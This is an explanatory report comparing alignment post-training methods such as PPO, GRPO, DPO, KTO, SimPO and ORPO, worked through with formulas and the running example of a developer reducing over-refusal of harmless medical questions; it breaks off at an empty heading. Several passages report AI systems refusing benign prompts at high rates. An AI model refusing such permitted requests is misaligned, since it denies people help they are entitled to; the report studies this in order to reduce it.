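# Simplicity versus control in choosing alignment training methods for deployed language models

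## What is a developer choosing between?

A large language model begins with pretraining, in which its developer trains a neural network only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in trillions of tokens from web pages, books and code. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the fragment "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with only pretraining, answers George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, gives two sentences about Bush's terms in office and stops.

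Post-training is all the training between those two models. It gives an assistant its question-and-answer format and tone, and largely determines which requests the assistant declines. Simple post-training methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), need little more than a file of labelled examples and a frozen copy of the model. In other methods, the developer builds an explicit score for good behaviour and trains the model to raise it. These methods are more complex but give the developer more to adjust. The developer is therefore choosing partly between simplicity and control, which here means the ability to state what behaviour they want and to adjust one part of it deliberately.

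### One prompt through the training stages

The usual historical starting point is OpenAI's InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built it from GPT-3 in three steps: supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. A reader can follow all three with one prompt, "Explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old", which Lambert (2026) uses as a teaching example in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*.

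In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a person writes a good answer to a prompt, and training raises the probability that the model produces each token of that answer. The model learns to imitate good answers but gets no examples of worse ones. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this step and a team of about 40 contractors for its labelling as a whole.

What SFT changes, and what every later step changes too, is a set of probabilities. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, accordingly treat the model as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. If x is the prompt and the response y consists of the tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, the policy π gives

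π(y | x) = π(t₁ | x) × π(t₂ | x, t₁) × π(t₃ | x, t₁, t₂) × …

On this view, making the model refuse less means shifting probability from refusals to answers on some prompts, and preferably not on others.

The next step is to collect preference pairs. The fine-tuned model produces more than one response to the moon-landing prompt. In Lambert's example, one response opens by saying the Apollo program "culminated in a successful lunar landing", while the other describes people building a special rocket and two astronauts coming home safely. A labeller picks the second. The two responses, with a label marking the better one, make a preference pair, and nobody has had to write down what makes an explanation suitable for a six-year-old. To get more out of each labeller's time, OpenAI had them rank between four and nine responses at once, since a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

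To turn such choices into a score, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the probability of a judge preferring response 1 to response 2 is

P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give even odds, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing. The formula leaves room for disagreement, which is just as well: Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

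A reward model is a separate network that learns these scores. It is typically a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts it to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the pairs, which pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. The fit is rough. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who provided their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. The score also loses information, because a labeller may prefer a response for being accurate, kind, cautious or merely long, and all of those reasons are combined into one number.

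The last step is preference training proper. The policy writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO, in InstructGPT's case) makes high-scoring responses more likely. The 31,000 prompts for this step needed no human labels. Left unchecked, though, the policy would drift towards odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore keep a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this step, and charge the policy for moving away from it. With π₀ as the reference model, the objective is to choose the policy π that maximises

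E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The objective is to maximize the average score minus a penalty for changing the model. This KL penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over responses that the policy writes. A response that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference model has a log ratio of about 2.3, so at β = 0.1 it needs 0.23 of extra reward to offset the penalty. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy among the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The paper's method, DPO, pursues the same objective directly from the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. β limits how far the policy moves in total, but doesn't determine which behaviours change.

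The recipe worked well enough to become the template. OpenAI's labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time. Lambert recounts that recipes since then have used more stages, far more data and, in several recent models, a final step that merges the skills of separate specialist models into one.

### The four quantities

Pipeline complexity is the number of models, stages and tuned settings that a method requires. InstructGPT had three stages. Its reinforcement learning step used four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model, which PPO uses to estimate expected reward. The settings included learning rates, batch sizes, β and a weight for mixing pretraining text back in. Anyone can check this count, but it is crude because one unstable setting can take an engineer more time than three harmless ones.

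Compute cost is the number of GPU-hours used, including those for sampling and grading responses. Older reports often give arithmetic operations instead. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) cites 4.9 petaflop/s-days for InstructGPT's SFT and 60 for its PPO step, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Reinforcement learning therefore took about twelve times the compute of SFT but less than 2% of that of pretraining, though these figures leave out the cost of the human labels. The total also depends on which runs are counted. For the SFT stage of Olmo 3 Think 32B, an open reasoning model, the developers tried four learning rates on 256 GPUs each for 36 hours, which took roughly 37,000 GPU-hours. Counting only the winning run would give a quarter of that. Lambert estimates that developing a recipe takes 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few training runs.

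Flexibility is whether the developer can state several objectives separately and give each a weight. With a flexible method, a developer can make honesty count for more, relative to helpfulness, without collecting new labels. InstructGPT's method did not allow this. Apart from a term that preserved skills learned in pretraining, its objective contained only a single score for overall preference. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They acknowledged the mismatch, but the trained reward model had no separate weights they could adjust to correct it.

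Independent adjustment is how far a developer can change one behaviour without changing others. Measuring it requires testing both the target behaviour and those that should stay the same, before and after training. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports a clear failure in two versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that other researchers had tuned for safety. Both versions handled all of the most direct harmful requests safely, as intended, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.6% in the original model to 41.2% in one version and 36.4% in the other. Smaller changes are harder to interpret because scores vary even without retraining. Repeated runs of the same models during Olmo 3's development gave a standard deviation of 0.22 points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 1.48 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. A two-point drop would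 therefore be much stronger evidence of a real change on MMLU than on GPQA.

A flexible objective lets a developer weight each behaviour separately, but that does not guarantee that the behaviours can be adjusted independently. In the trained network, two behaviours with separate weights in the objective may still depend on the same internal features, so changing the weight on one may also change the other.

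### A developer with too many medical refusals

Suppose a developer finds that its assistant refuses harmless medical questions, such as how two common drugs interact. This fault is called over-refusal, which the benchmark *OR-Bench* (2024) defines as refusing to help when a safe and plausible answer is possible. The developer wants fewer of these refusals but no change in how the assistant handles dangerous requests, such as how to poison someone without detection.

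How often models refuse medical questions depends heavily on the system. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages and found refusal rates between zero and 0.44%. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Claude Opus 5 refused 10 of 610 mental-health conversations, mostly ones that involved psychiatric medication or a clinician asking about patient care. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 17.4% of a set of medical licensing questions and 99.4% of a rare-disease benchmark. Two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused almost none of either.

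Every Fable 5 refusal on the rare-disease benchmark came back as a refusal code with no text, and on another benchmark some of the blocked responses already contained substantial clinical reasoning. The refusals therefore seem to come from a filter around the model rather than from the model's training. If so, more post-training won't fix them, so the developer should find out which component causes the refusals before changing anything else.

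Suppose it is the policy. The developer now has to track the refusal rate on harmless medical prompts together with the rate on dangerous ones, as *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) does in its audit of many models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models and found almost no correlation (−0.099) between how often a model carried out harmful instructions and how often it refused harmless ones, so a model can do well on both. But this result compares finished models from different developers, so it is weak evidence about how training one model to change its refusals will affect it. The jump from 1.6% to 41.2% is more relevant to that question. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, offer an explanation. When a developer trains a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, the model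 learns to treat innocent wording in those requests, as well as the harmful content, as a cue to refuse. For example, a question about a lethal dose shares most of its vocabulary with a question about a safe dose.

One option is to change the labels. If the original labellers had vague instructions and leaned towards caution, the developer can rewrite the instructions, collect new preference pairs and train again, including the reward model if there is one. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe this problem at OpenAI in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. Some of their annotators favoured responses to self-harm requests that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users in other countries. The paper notes that fixing such data is slow and expensive. A narrower edit may sometimes be enough. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the safety answers in training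 data into the statement of refusal and the reasons for it, and finds that the statement contributes significantly to false refusals.

A reward weight is quicker to change, provided that over-refusal has its own term in the reward. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example of such a term. A grader model reads the answer to a prompt already known to be harmless and scores its over-refusal from 0 to 10 against a written rubric. The reward is 1 minus a tenth of that score, so an answer with a brief disclaimer scores 2 and gets a reward of 0.8, while a flat refusal with a lecture scores 10 and gets 0. The developer could run this on medical prompts, add the term to the existing reward and raise its weight until refusals fall. The term doesn't cover dangerous prompts, however, so keeping the model's behavior on those unchanged would need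 a separate term or set of prompts.

The developer could instead edit a rule. Mu and colleagues wrote down which categories of request the model should refuse and which it should answer, and described good and bad responses with yes-or-no statements, such as whether a response contains judgmental language. A grader model checks each statement, and the system adds a weighted sum of the results to the score from a reward model that measures only helpfulness. With this kind of system, the developer would move ordinary medication questions into the category to answer, refit the weights and repeat the reinforcement learning. The change is explicit and someone else can review it, but it still requires a training run.

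Changing the system prompt, a block of instructions that precedes every conversation, requires no training. A developer can add a line about medical questions in the morning and delete it in the afternoon. Strictly, this falls outside control through training, but retraining has to improve on it to justify the extra work. It is uncertain how much a system prompt can change a model's behavior. When Okonkwo and colleagues reworded their rare-disease prompt in neutral terms, Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of the 1,115 cases it had refused before, though this was a change to the user's message rather than to a system prompt.

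## How do the main methods work, and what does each leave out?

Every method compared here changes the policy's parameters to raise or lower log π(y | x), the log-probability of a response y to a prompt x. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), writes SFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO as one formula in which each response gets a multiplier, positive to make it more likely and negative to make it less likely. The methods differ in where the responses come from and how the training program calculates the multiplier. In SFT, the responses come from a file and the multiplier is always 1. PPO uses the most components to produce the responses and multipliers, and the simpler methods remove some of them.

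### One PPO update

Take the developer who wants fewer refusals of harmless medical questions, and a prompt that asks whether two common painkillers are safe together. The policy samples a response, and the program stores the probability that the policy gave to each token. The reward model reads the finished response and gives it one score, say 1.5. The reference model then processes the same tokens, so that the program can charge the KL penalty token by token:

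reward at token t = (score, at the last token only) − β · [log π(t) − log π₀(t)]

Here π(t) is the probability of token t given everything before it.

A score of 1.5 means little alone. If the policy's responses to this prompt usually score 2, this one is poor. The value model therefore predicts, before each token, how much reward is still to come. Writing Vₜ for the prediction before token t, rₜ for the reward at that token, and leaving out a discount factor, the surprise at token t is

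δₜ = rₜ + Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

In PPO, a token's multiplier is its advantage, which is the surprise at that token plus the later surprises, with more distant ones weighted less. Suppose the value model's prediction is 0.9 before the response begins and rises to 1.3 after the first word, "Yes". Without the KL penalty, the surprise at that word is 0.4. A good value model can therefore direct credit to the tokens that affected the reward.

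The program then changes the policy, usually in several steps on the same batch of responses, since sampling them was slow. The danger is that the policy moves too far on evidence from a few samples. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this by clipping. If ρ is a token's current probability divided by its probability at the time of sampling, and A is its advantage, PPO maximises the average of

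min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where clip holds ρ within the stated range. They suggested ε = 0.2. A token with a positive advantage that the policy sampled at probability 0.10 then earns nothing more once its probability passes 0.12, and a token with a negative advantage earns nothing more once it drops below 0.08. If a token has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum keeps the full incentive to bring it back. A separate squared-error loss improves the value model's predictions.

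Schulman and colleagues compared ways of limiting policy updates on seven simulated robot tasks, where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. The average score was −0.39 with no limit, 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, and 0.72 with the best fixed KL penalty. The results show that some limit matters, but they come from tiny networks trained on robot tasks, so they don't show how much clipping helps a language model.

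Clipping limits how far one round of updates can move the policy from the one that produced the batch, while the KL penalty limits the policy's total distance from the reference model. The 2017 paper also tested a penalty whose coefficient, β, adjusts automatically. After each round, the program measures the KL divergence from the previous policy, halves β if the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5, and doubles β if it is more than 1.5 times the target. A developer can apply the same rule to the distance from the reference model, and so choose how far the policy should drift instead of guessing which β will produce that drift.

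### GRPO without a value model

The value model is usually about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train for text, because the score arrives only at the last token and the model has to work out what it implies for all the earlier ones. GRPO drops the value model and asks the policy for a group of responses to the same prompt. The average score of the group then does the work of the prediction:

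advantage of response i = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy gives four responses to the painkiller question. Two clear answers score 1, an answer buried in disclaimers scores 0.5 and a refusal scores 0. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.41, so the advantages are 0.90, 0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. The program applies each response's advantage to every token in that response and makes a clipped update, as in PPO. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question and made only one update per batch, so ρ was always 1 and the clipping had no effect.

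GRPO thus can't credit tokens individually. Every token in the refusal gets −1.51, including those in a polite opening that did no harm. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version that recovers some of this detail by scoring each step of a mathematical solution. Each token gets the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it, so this version needs a reward model that can judge unfinished solutions.

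The normalisation also limits what a developer can adjust. If the policy refuses a prompt all 64 times and every refusal gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no reward signal, however heavily the developer weights over-refusal. Multiplying all the rewards by ten also has no effect, because the mean and standard deviation grow by the same factor. In PPO, this would be equivalent to dividing β by ten. With GRPO, a developer can still change the relative weights of the reward's parts, but has to use β to change the weight of the whole reward against the KL penalty.

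The penalty itself moves from the reward into the loss. For each token, the program adds β times

π₀/π − log(π₀/π) − 1

which is zero when the policy and the reference model agree and positive otherwise. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04.

Lambert notes that GRPO needs one fewer full set of model weights than PPO, and that developers often run it with far more samples per prompt because the advantage depends entirely on comparing answers within the group. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, also removes the reference model by omitting the KL penalty, and the reward model by using a rule that compares answers with the known solution. The policy is the only network left. This scoring works because a program can check a mathematical answer, but a program can't check the tone of a medical answer in the same way.

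### From the reward objective to the DPO loss

PPO and GRPO improve the policy by trial and error. DPO relies on the fact that the best policy for the KL-penalised objective has a known formula. For one prompt, the objective is to maximise the average, over the policy's own responses, of

r(x, y) − β · [log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)]

Dividing by −β turns this into minimising the average of

log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) − r(x, y)/β

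Now define a new distribution π*, which takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by exp(r/β):

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The normalising term Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logs gives log π₀ + r/β = log π* + log Z. After substitution, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x), where the KL divergence is the average of log π − log π*. Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π*.

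A toy case with only three possible responses shows how the formula works.

| Response | π₀ | Reward | π₀ · exp(r) | π* at β = 1 | π* at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

At β = 1, the fourth column adds up to Z = 2.79, and dividing each entry by Z gives the fifth column. Response C goes from least likely to most likely. Doubling β makes the three responses almost equally likely, while at β = 0.1 response C would have more than 99.99% of the probability.

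Nobody can use the formula directly on a language model, because Z(x) covers every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ responses of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

In the toy case at β = 1, log Z is 1.03. The log ratio for C is log(0.529/0.2) = 0.97, and adding 1.03 gives back its reward of 2. For A it is log(0.179/0.5) = −1.03, and adding 1.03 gives 0. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, which is

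(0.97 + 1.03) − (−1.03 + 1.03) = 2

The 1.03 appears in both brackets and cancels, so the two log ratios are enough. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) gives its own version of this argument, in which the term cancels when the two responses answer the same prompt. Different prompts have different values of Z.

Write d(y) for the log ratio log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x), with the policy in training in place of π*. Putting β · d(y) where a reward model's score would go in the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss for one pair:

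−log σ(β · [d(chosen) − d(rejected)])

This is the loss that trains a reward model, except that minimising it trains the policy itself.

For each pair, a DPO update needs the log-probability of both responses under the policy and under the reference model. No model generates text. Suppose the chosen response answers the painkiller question and the rejected one refuses. The reference model gives them log-probabilities of −40 and −33, and the partly trained policy gives −38 and −36. The log ratios are then d(chosen) = 2 and d(rejected) = −3, so the gap is 5. At β = 0.1 the loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start, when both log ratios were zero.

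The update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, scaling both changes by β · σ(−β · gap). This multiplier is 0.038 for this pair, down from 0.05 at the start. It would be 0.062 if the gap were 5 in the wrong direction, so the pairs that the policy ranks worst get the largest push. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

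The loss depends only on the gap, so lowering it does not by itself guarantee that the chosen response becomes more likely. In the example, the policy is still about seven times as likely to produce the refusal as the answer, because the refusal started out much more likely. The loss would also be 0.47 if the log-probabilities of the answer and the refusal had fallen to −43 and −41, making the answer less likely than before training.

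### What a developer gives up with DPO

First, DPO has no reward model separate from the policy. With PPO or GRPO, the developer can test the reward model on a few hundred medical answers before any reinforcement learning and, if it favours refusals, fix it. With DPO, β · d(y) gives a score for any response, but only after the policy has been trained, and the developer cannot correct the score without retraining the policy. The scores also cannot be compared across prompts, because each equals the reward minus β · log Z(x), which varies by prompt. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore does not show which response is better.

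DPO leaves out a separate reward model that the developer can test and edit, but this does not limit what it can learn in principle. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, for every reward function there is a policy whose log ratio expresses it, up to a constant for each prompt. The constant affects neither the preferences nor the best policy.

With DPO, the developer cannot raise the weight of an over-refusal term or add a rule, as they could with an explicit reward. A preference pair records only the labeller's overall verdict, and Lambert notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO gives every pair equal weight. The developer can drop or repeat pairs, but that changes the weight of whole examples, not of the individual reasons for the labeller's verdict.

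R-DPO, one of the methods compared in *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), is a partial exception. It adds the difference in length between the two responses, with an adjustable weight, to the expression inside σ. A developer could in principle do the same with any property that a program can calculate for stored responses. Such a term still applies only to the stored responses, whereas a rule in a PPO reward applies to whatever the policy produces.

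DPO also fixes the strength of the KL penalty through β in the loss. PPO measures the policy's distance from the reference model on fresh responses, which DPO does not do, and the developer can raise β if the policy drifts too fast. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) say DPO's KL constraint holds at the optimal solution but not on the way there, and use this to explain why DPO overfits more easily than PPO. Changing β in DPO also requires another run, but Lambert considers it easier to tune in many ways than with online reinforcement learning. For a developer who can do several short runs, that may matter more than being able to adjust β during one.

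DPO's last limitation is that it doesn't sample responses from the policy during training. Suppose the data for the toy case contain only comparisons of A and B. The probabilities 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 satisfy those comparisons, but so do 0.04, 0.06 and 0.90, because the ratio of B to A is the same. The DPO loss is therefore the same for both policies, even if C is a dangerous answer. PPO would soon sample C, and the reward model would score it. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem that offline methods such as DPO need data covering the responses of every policy that training might reach, while online methods need to cover only those of the best policy.

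PPO has an advantage here only if the reward model is right about C. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues identify two approximations in the usual pipeline. The first replaces pairwise preferences with a single score per response. The second assumes that a reward model stays accurate on responses unlike those it was trained on. DPO avoids the second but keeps the first, so a developer with a poor reward model loses less by switching to DPO than one with a good reward model.

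### IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO

Later methods changed DPO's loss, its data or its use of a reference model. Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which removes the approximation that DPO kept. If every label favours the answer over the refusal, the Bradley-Terry model can match the data only with an infinite gap in score. DPO's multiplier shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so training keeps widening it. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) attributes the problem to DPO's implicit reward, which has no upper bound and can overwhelm the KL term. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), a separately trained reward model provides some protection, and without one DPO may settle on a policy that always gives the same response.

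IPO instead maximises the probability that a judge prefers the policy's response to one from a fixed comparison policy, minus the KL penalty. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the penalty always counts for something. The resulting loss for one pair is

(d(chosen) − d(rejected) − 1/(2β))²

At β = 0.1, the target gap is 5. The painkiller pair's gap is already 5, so its loss is zero, and widening the gap further would raise the loss. IPO drops the hidden Bradley-Terry scores but still needs preference pairs and a reference model.

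Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) drops the pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, a psychological account in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each example is one response with a label of good or bad, so a user's thumbs-down on a needless refusal is enough, with no better answer to set beside it. The losses are

good response: λ(good) · [1 − σ(β · (d(y) − z₀))]

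bad response: λ(bad) · [1 − σ(β · (z₀ − d(y)))]

The reference point z₀ estimates the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. It prevents the policy from succeeding through a crude, general change that makes good responses more probable, because such a change also raises z₀. To avoid sampling, the program estimates z₀ by pairing each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt.

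KTO gives the developer two weights, λ(good) for good examples and λ(bad) for bad ones, which can be adjusted without new labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting them so that λ(good) times the number of good examples is between 1 and 1.5 times λ(bad) times the number of bad examples. With one good example for every ten bad ones and λ(bad) set to 1, λ(good) would be 10 to 15. Where avoiding bad responses matters more, as with toxic text, they suggest giving the bad examples more total weight than the good ones. These controls are blunt because λ(bad) applies equally to needless refusals, rudeness and dangerous advice. They can also affect tasks unevenly. In one of their experiments, reducing λ(good) from 1 to 0.5 lowered the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 52.6 to 30.5, but lowered the MMLU score only from 58.6 to 57.4.

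KTO also treats hard examples differently. DPO gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy orders most wrongly, including mislabelled ones. In KTO, the weight on a response falls toward zero as its log ratio becomes extreme in either direction. This protects against wrong labels, but the policy may also fail to learn from correct labels that conflict strongly with what it already does.

SimPO, short for simple preference optimization, removes the reference model. Meng and colleagues objected that DPO trains a log ratio, while a deployed model generates text from its own probabilities alone. After DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of their training pairs. They therefore used that average, a(y), as the implicit reward, and required the chosen response to win by a margin γ:

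−log σ(β · [a(chosen) − a(rejected)] − γ)

Suppose the answer about painkillers has 40 tokens and the refusal has 30. Their log-probabilities of −38 and −36 from before average −0.95 and −1.20 per token, so the answer has the higher average although its total is lower. At β = 2 and γ = 1, both within the range the paper recommends, the loss is −log σ(−0.5) = 0.97, so training continues to widen the gap between the averages.

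β no longer limits the distance from a reference model here; it only scales the difference between the averages. SimPO has no KL penalty at all, and Meng and colleagues rely on a low learning rate, varied data and the robustness of the model to keep it from forgetting what it knew. They measured a low KL divergence in their own runs. A developer who wants to restrict drift further has to train more gently or for less time.

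Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) needs neither a reference model nor a separate SFT stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, started from a side effect of SFT. When they fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on chosen responses alone, the rejected responses became more likely too, because both kinds are in the style of an assistant. ORPO therefore adds a penalty to the ordinary SFT loss:

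SFT loss on the chosen response − λ · log σ(log odds(chosen) − log odds(rejected))

The odds are P/(1 − P), where P is exp(a(y)), a typical per-token probability. For the painkiller pair, P is 0.39 for the answer and 0.30 for the refusal, so the odds are 0.63 and 0.43. Hong and colleagues set λ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models, so the loss is mostly imitation, with the comparison as a correction.

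The SFT term raises the chosen response's absolute probability, not just its probability relative to the rejected one. The chosen responses therefore have to be good enough to copy, whereas DPO can learn from a pair in which both are mediocre. Because the stages are combined, a developer who wants to change only the preferences also has to repeat the training in basic question answering.

### Rejection sampling and online DPO

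Some methods between PPO and offline DPO sample and score responses but keep a simple loss. In rejection sampling, the policy produces several responses to each prompt, a reward model or rule scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on the best ones as in SFT. *DeepSeekMath* kept the solutions with correct final answers. The multiplier is 1 for a response that passes and 0 for one that fails, so a failed response has no effect, whereas GRPO would make it less likely. The developer can draw all the samples from the starting model or keep drawing new ones from the policy as it changes.

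The scorer is again separate from the policy, which helps with control. The developer can store the samples with their scores, add a penalty for over-refusal, and pick a new set of top-scoring samples without generating more text. But if nearly every sample is a refusal, there may be no good answer to pick.

In online DPO, the current policy produces two or more responses, the scorer marks a better one and a worse one, and the program applies the DPO loss to that pair before sampling again. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained models this way and with PPO and GRPO, using the same 8-billion-parameter reward model for all three methods. Sampling only once, before training, takes less compute. For some of their experiments, Meng and colleagues drew five responses per prompt from the starting model, scored them with a ranking model, paired the highest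 with the lowest, and trained offline on those pairs. Repeating that cycle a few times gives iterative DPO.

These versions restore much of what offline DPO removed. The developer can inspect the scorer, add a rule to it and produce new pairs without new human labels, and the pairs now show what the policy actually does. But a pair still records only which response won. An answer that beats a refusal by 0.51 to 0.49 makes the same pair as one that wins by 1 to 0, so a small change in the weight on over-refusal has no effect unless it reverses a ranking or changes which responses are paired. β also remains inside the loss. HyPO, a hybrid that Raheja and Pochhi describe, addresses this by adding a separately weighted KL penalty measured on fresh samples. Each of these repairs brings back a part that DPO had removed, so one can't tell much from the name "DPO" alone about how simple a pipeline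 is or how much its developer can adjust.

### The methods side by side

The table assumes a learned reward model unless otherwise noted. It leaves out the learning rate, the length of training and the choice of prompts or examples, which a developer can change with any method. The smaller memory figure for DPO comes from calculating the reference model's log-probabilities once, before training, and storing them, as Lambert describes.

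| Method | Models in memory | Samples during training? | Data it needs | Settings to change without new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, reference, reward, value | Yes | Prompts and a scorer | Reward terms and their weights; β, even during a run; clipping range |
| GRPO | Policy, reference, reward; policy alone with a rule as scorer and no KL penalty | Yes, a group per prompt | Prompts and a scorer | Reward terms and their weights; β; group size; clipping range |
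| Online DPO | Policy, reference, reward | Yes | Prompts and a scorer | Reward terms and their weights; β |
| Rejection sampling | Policy and reward for sampling; policy alone for training | Before training, or in rounds | Prompts and a scorer | Reward terms and their weights; samples per prompt; share of samples kept |
| DPO | Policy, reference; policy alone with stored log-probabilities | No | Preference pairs | β |
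| IPO | As for DPO | No | Preference pairs | β, which sets the target gap |
| KTO | Policy, reference | No | Single responses with a good or bad label | β; λ(good) and λ(bad) |
| SimPO | Policy | No | Preference pairs | β, as a scale only; margin γ |
| ORPO | Policy | No | Preference pairs with chosen responses worth imitating | λ, the weight on the comparison |

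## How much compute and engineering does a simpler method save?

DPO saves compute by leaving out the extra models and the sampling, but the amount depends on the task. In two comparisons published in 2026, reinforcement learning took between 1.6 and about 10 times as many GPU-hours as DPO. The ratios differ partly because the responses differed in length and partly because the researchers counted different parts of the work.

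### Where the cost arises

In *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) measure a training method's computation by its work and depth. Work is the total number of arithmetic operations. Depth is the longest chain of operations that must run one after another, so it limits training speed no matter how many GPUs a developer uses.

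One unit of compute here is a forward pass, in which a network reads a prompt and a response once. The backward pass, which calculates how to change the parameters, takes about twice as much compute, so a training update takes three units. If all the models are the same size, PPO takes ten units: about one for the policy to write a response, one each for the reference, reward and value models to read it, and three each to update the policy and the value model. GRPO has no value model, which saves four units. DPO also needs no reward model and no newly written response, which saves two more and leaves one unit for the reference model and three for the policy.

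Training a model also takes more memory than keeping it frozen. Training with Adam, the usual optimiser, requires storing four numbers for each parameter: the parameter itself, its gradient and two running averages. A frozen model needs only the parameter.

| Method | Work per response, in forward passes | Numbers stored per policy parameter | Generates text during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 | 10 | Yes |
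| GRPO | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| DPO | 4 | 5 | No |

For a policy with 7 billion parameters, PPO stores 70 billion numbers, GRPO 42 billion and DPO 35 billion. Each also needs working memory that grows with the length of the text. Developers can reduce the difference by compressing the frozen models or moving them to other machines.

By this count, DPO does only a third less arithmetic per response than GRPO. It saves more on steps that must run in sequence. GRPO generates responses one token at a time, so a 1,000-token response takes 1,000 forward passes in sequence. DPO trains on existing text, so it processes all 1,000 tokens in one pass. Besta and colleagues cite a report from OpenRLHF, an open training library, that generating and scoring responses took more than 90% of the running time of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

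Good engineering can recover some of that time. A developer can score finished responses while longer ones are still being generated, though this uses more memory. In AMD experiments described by Besta and colleagues, keeping a whole 7-billion-parameter model on each GPU, instead of splitting it over two or four, sped up generation by 2.3 to 4.3 times. This speedup is as large as many of the measured differences between methods, so a published ratio partly reflects how well somebody configured the sampler.

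### Short answers on four GPUs

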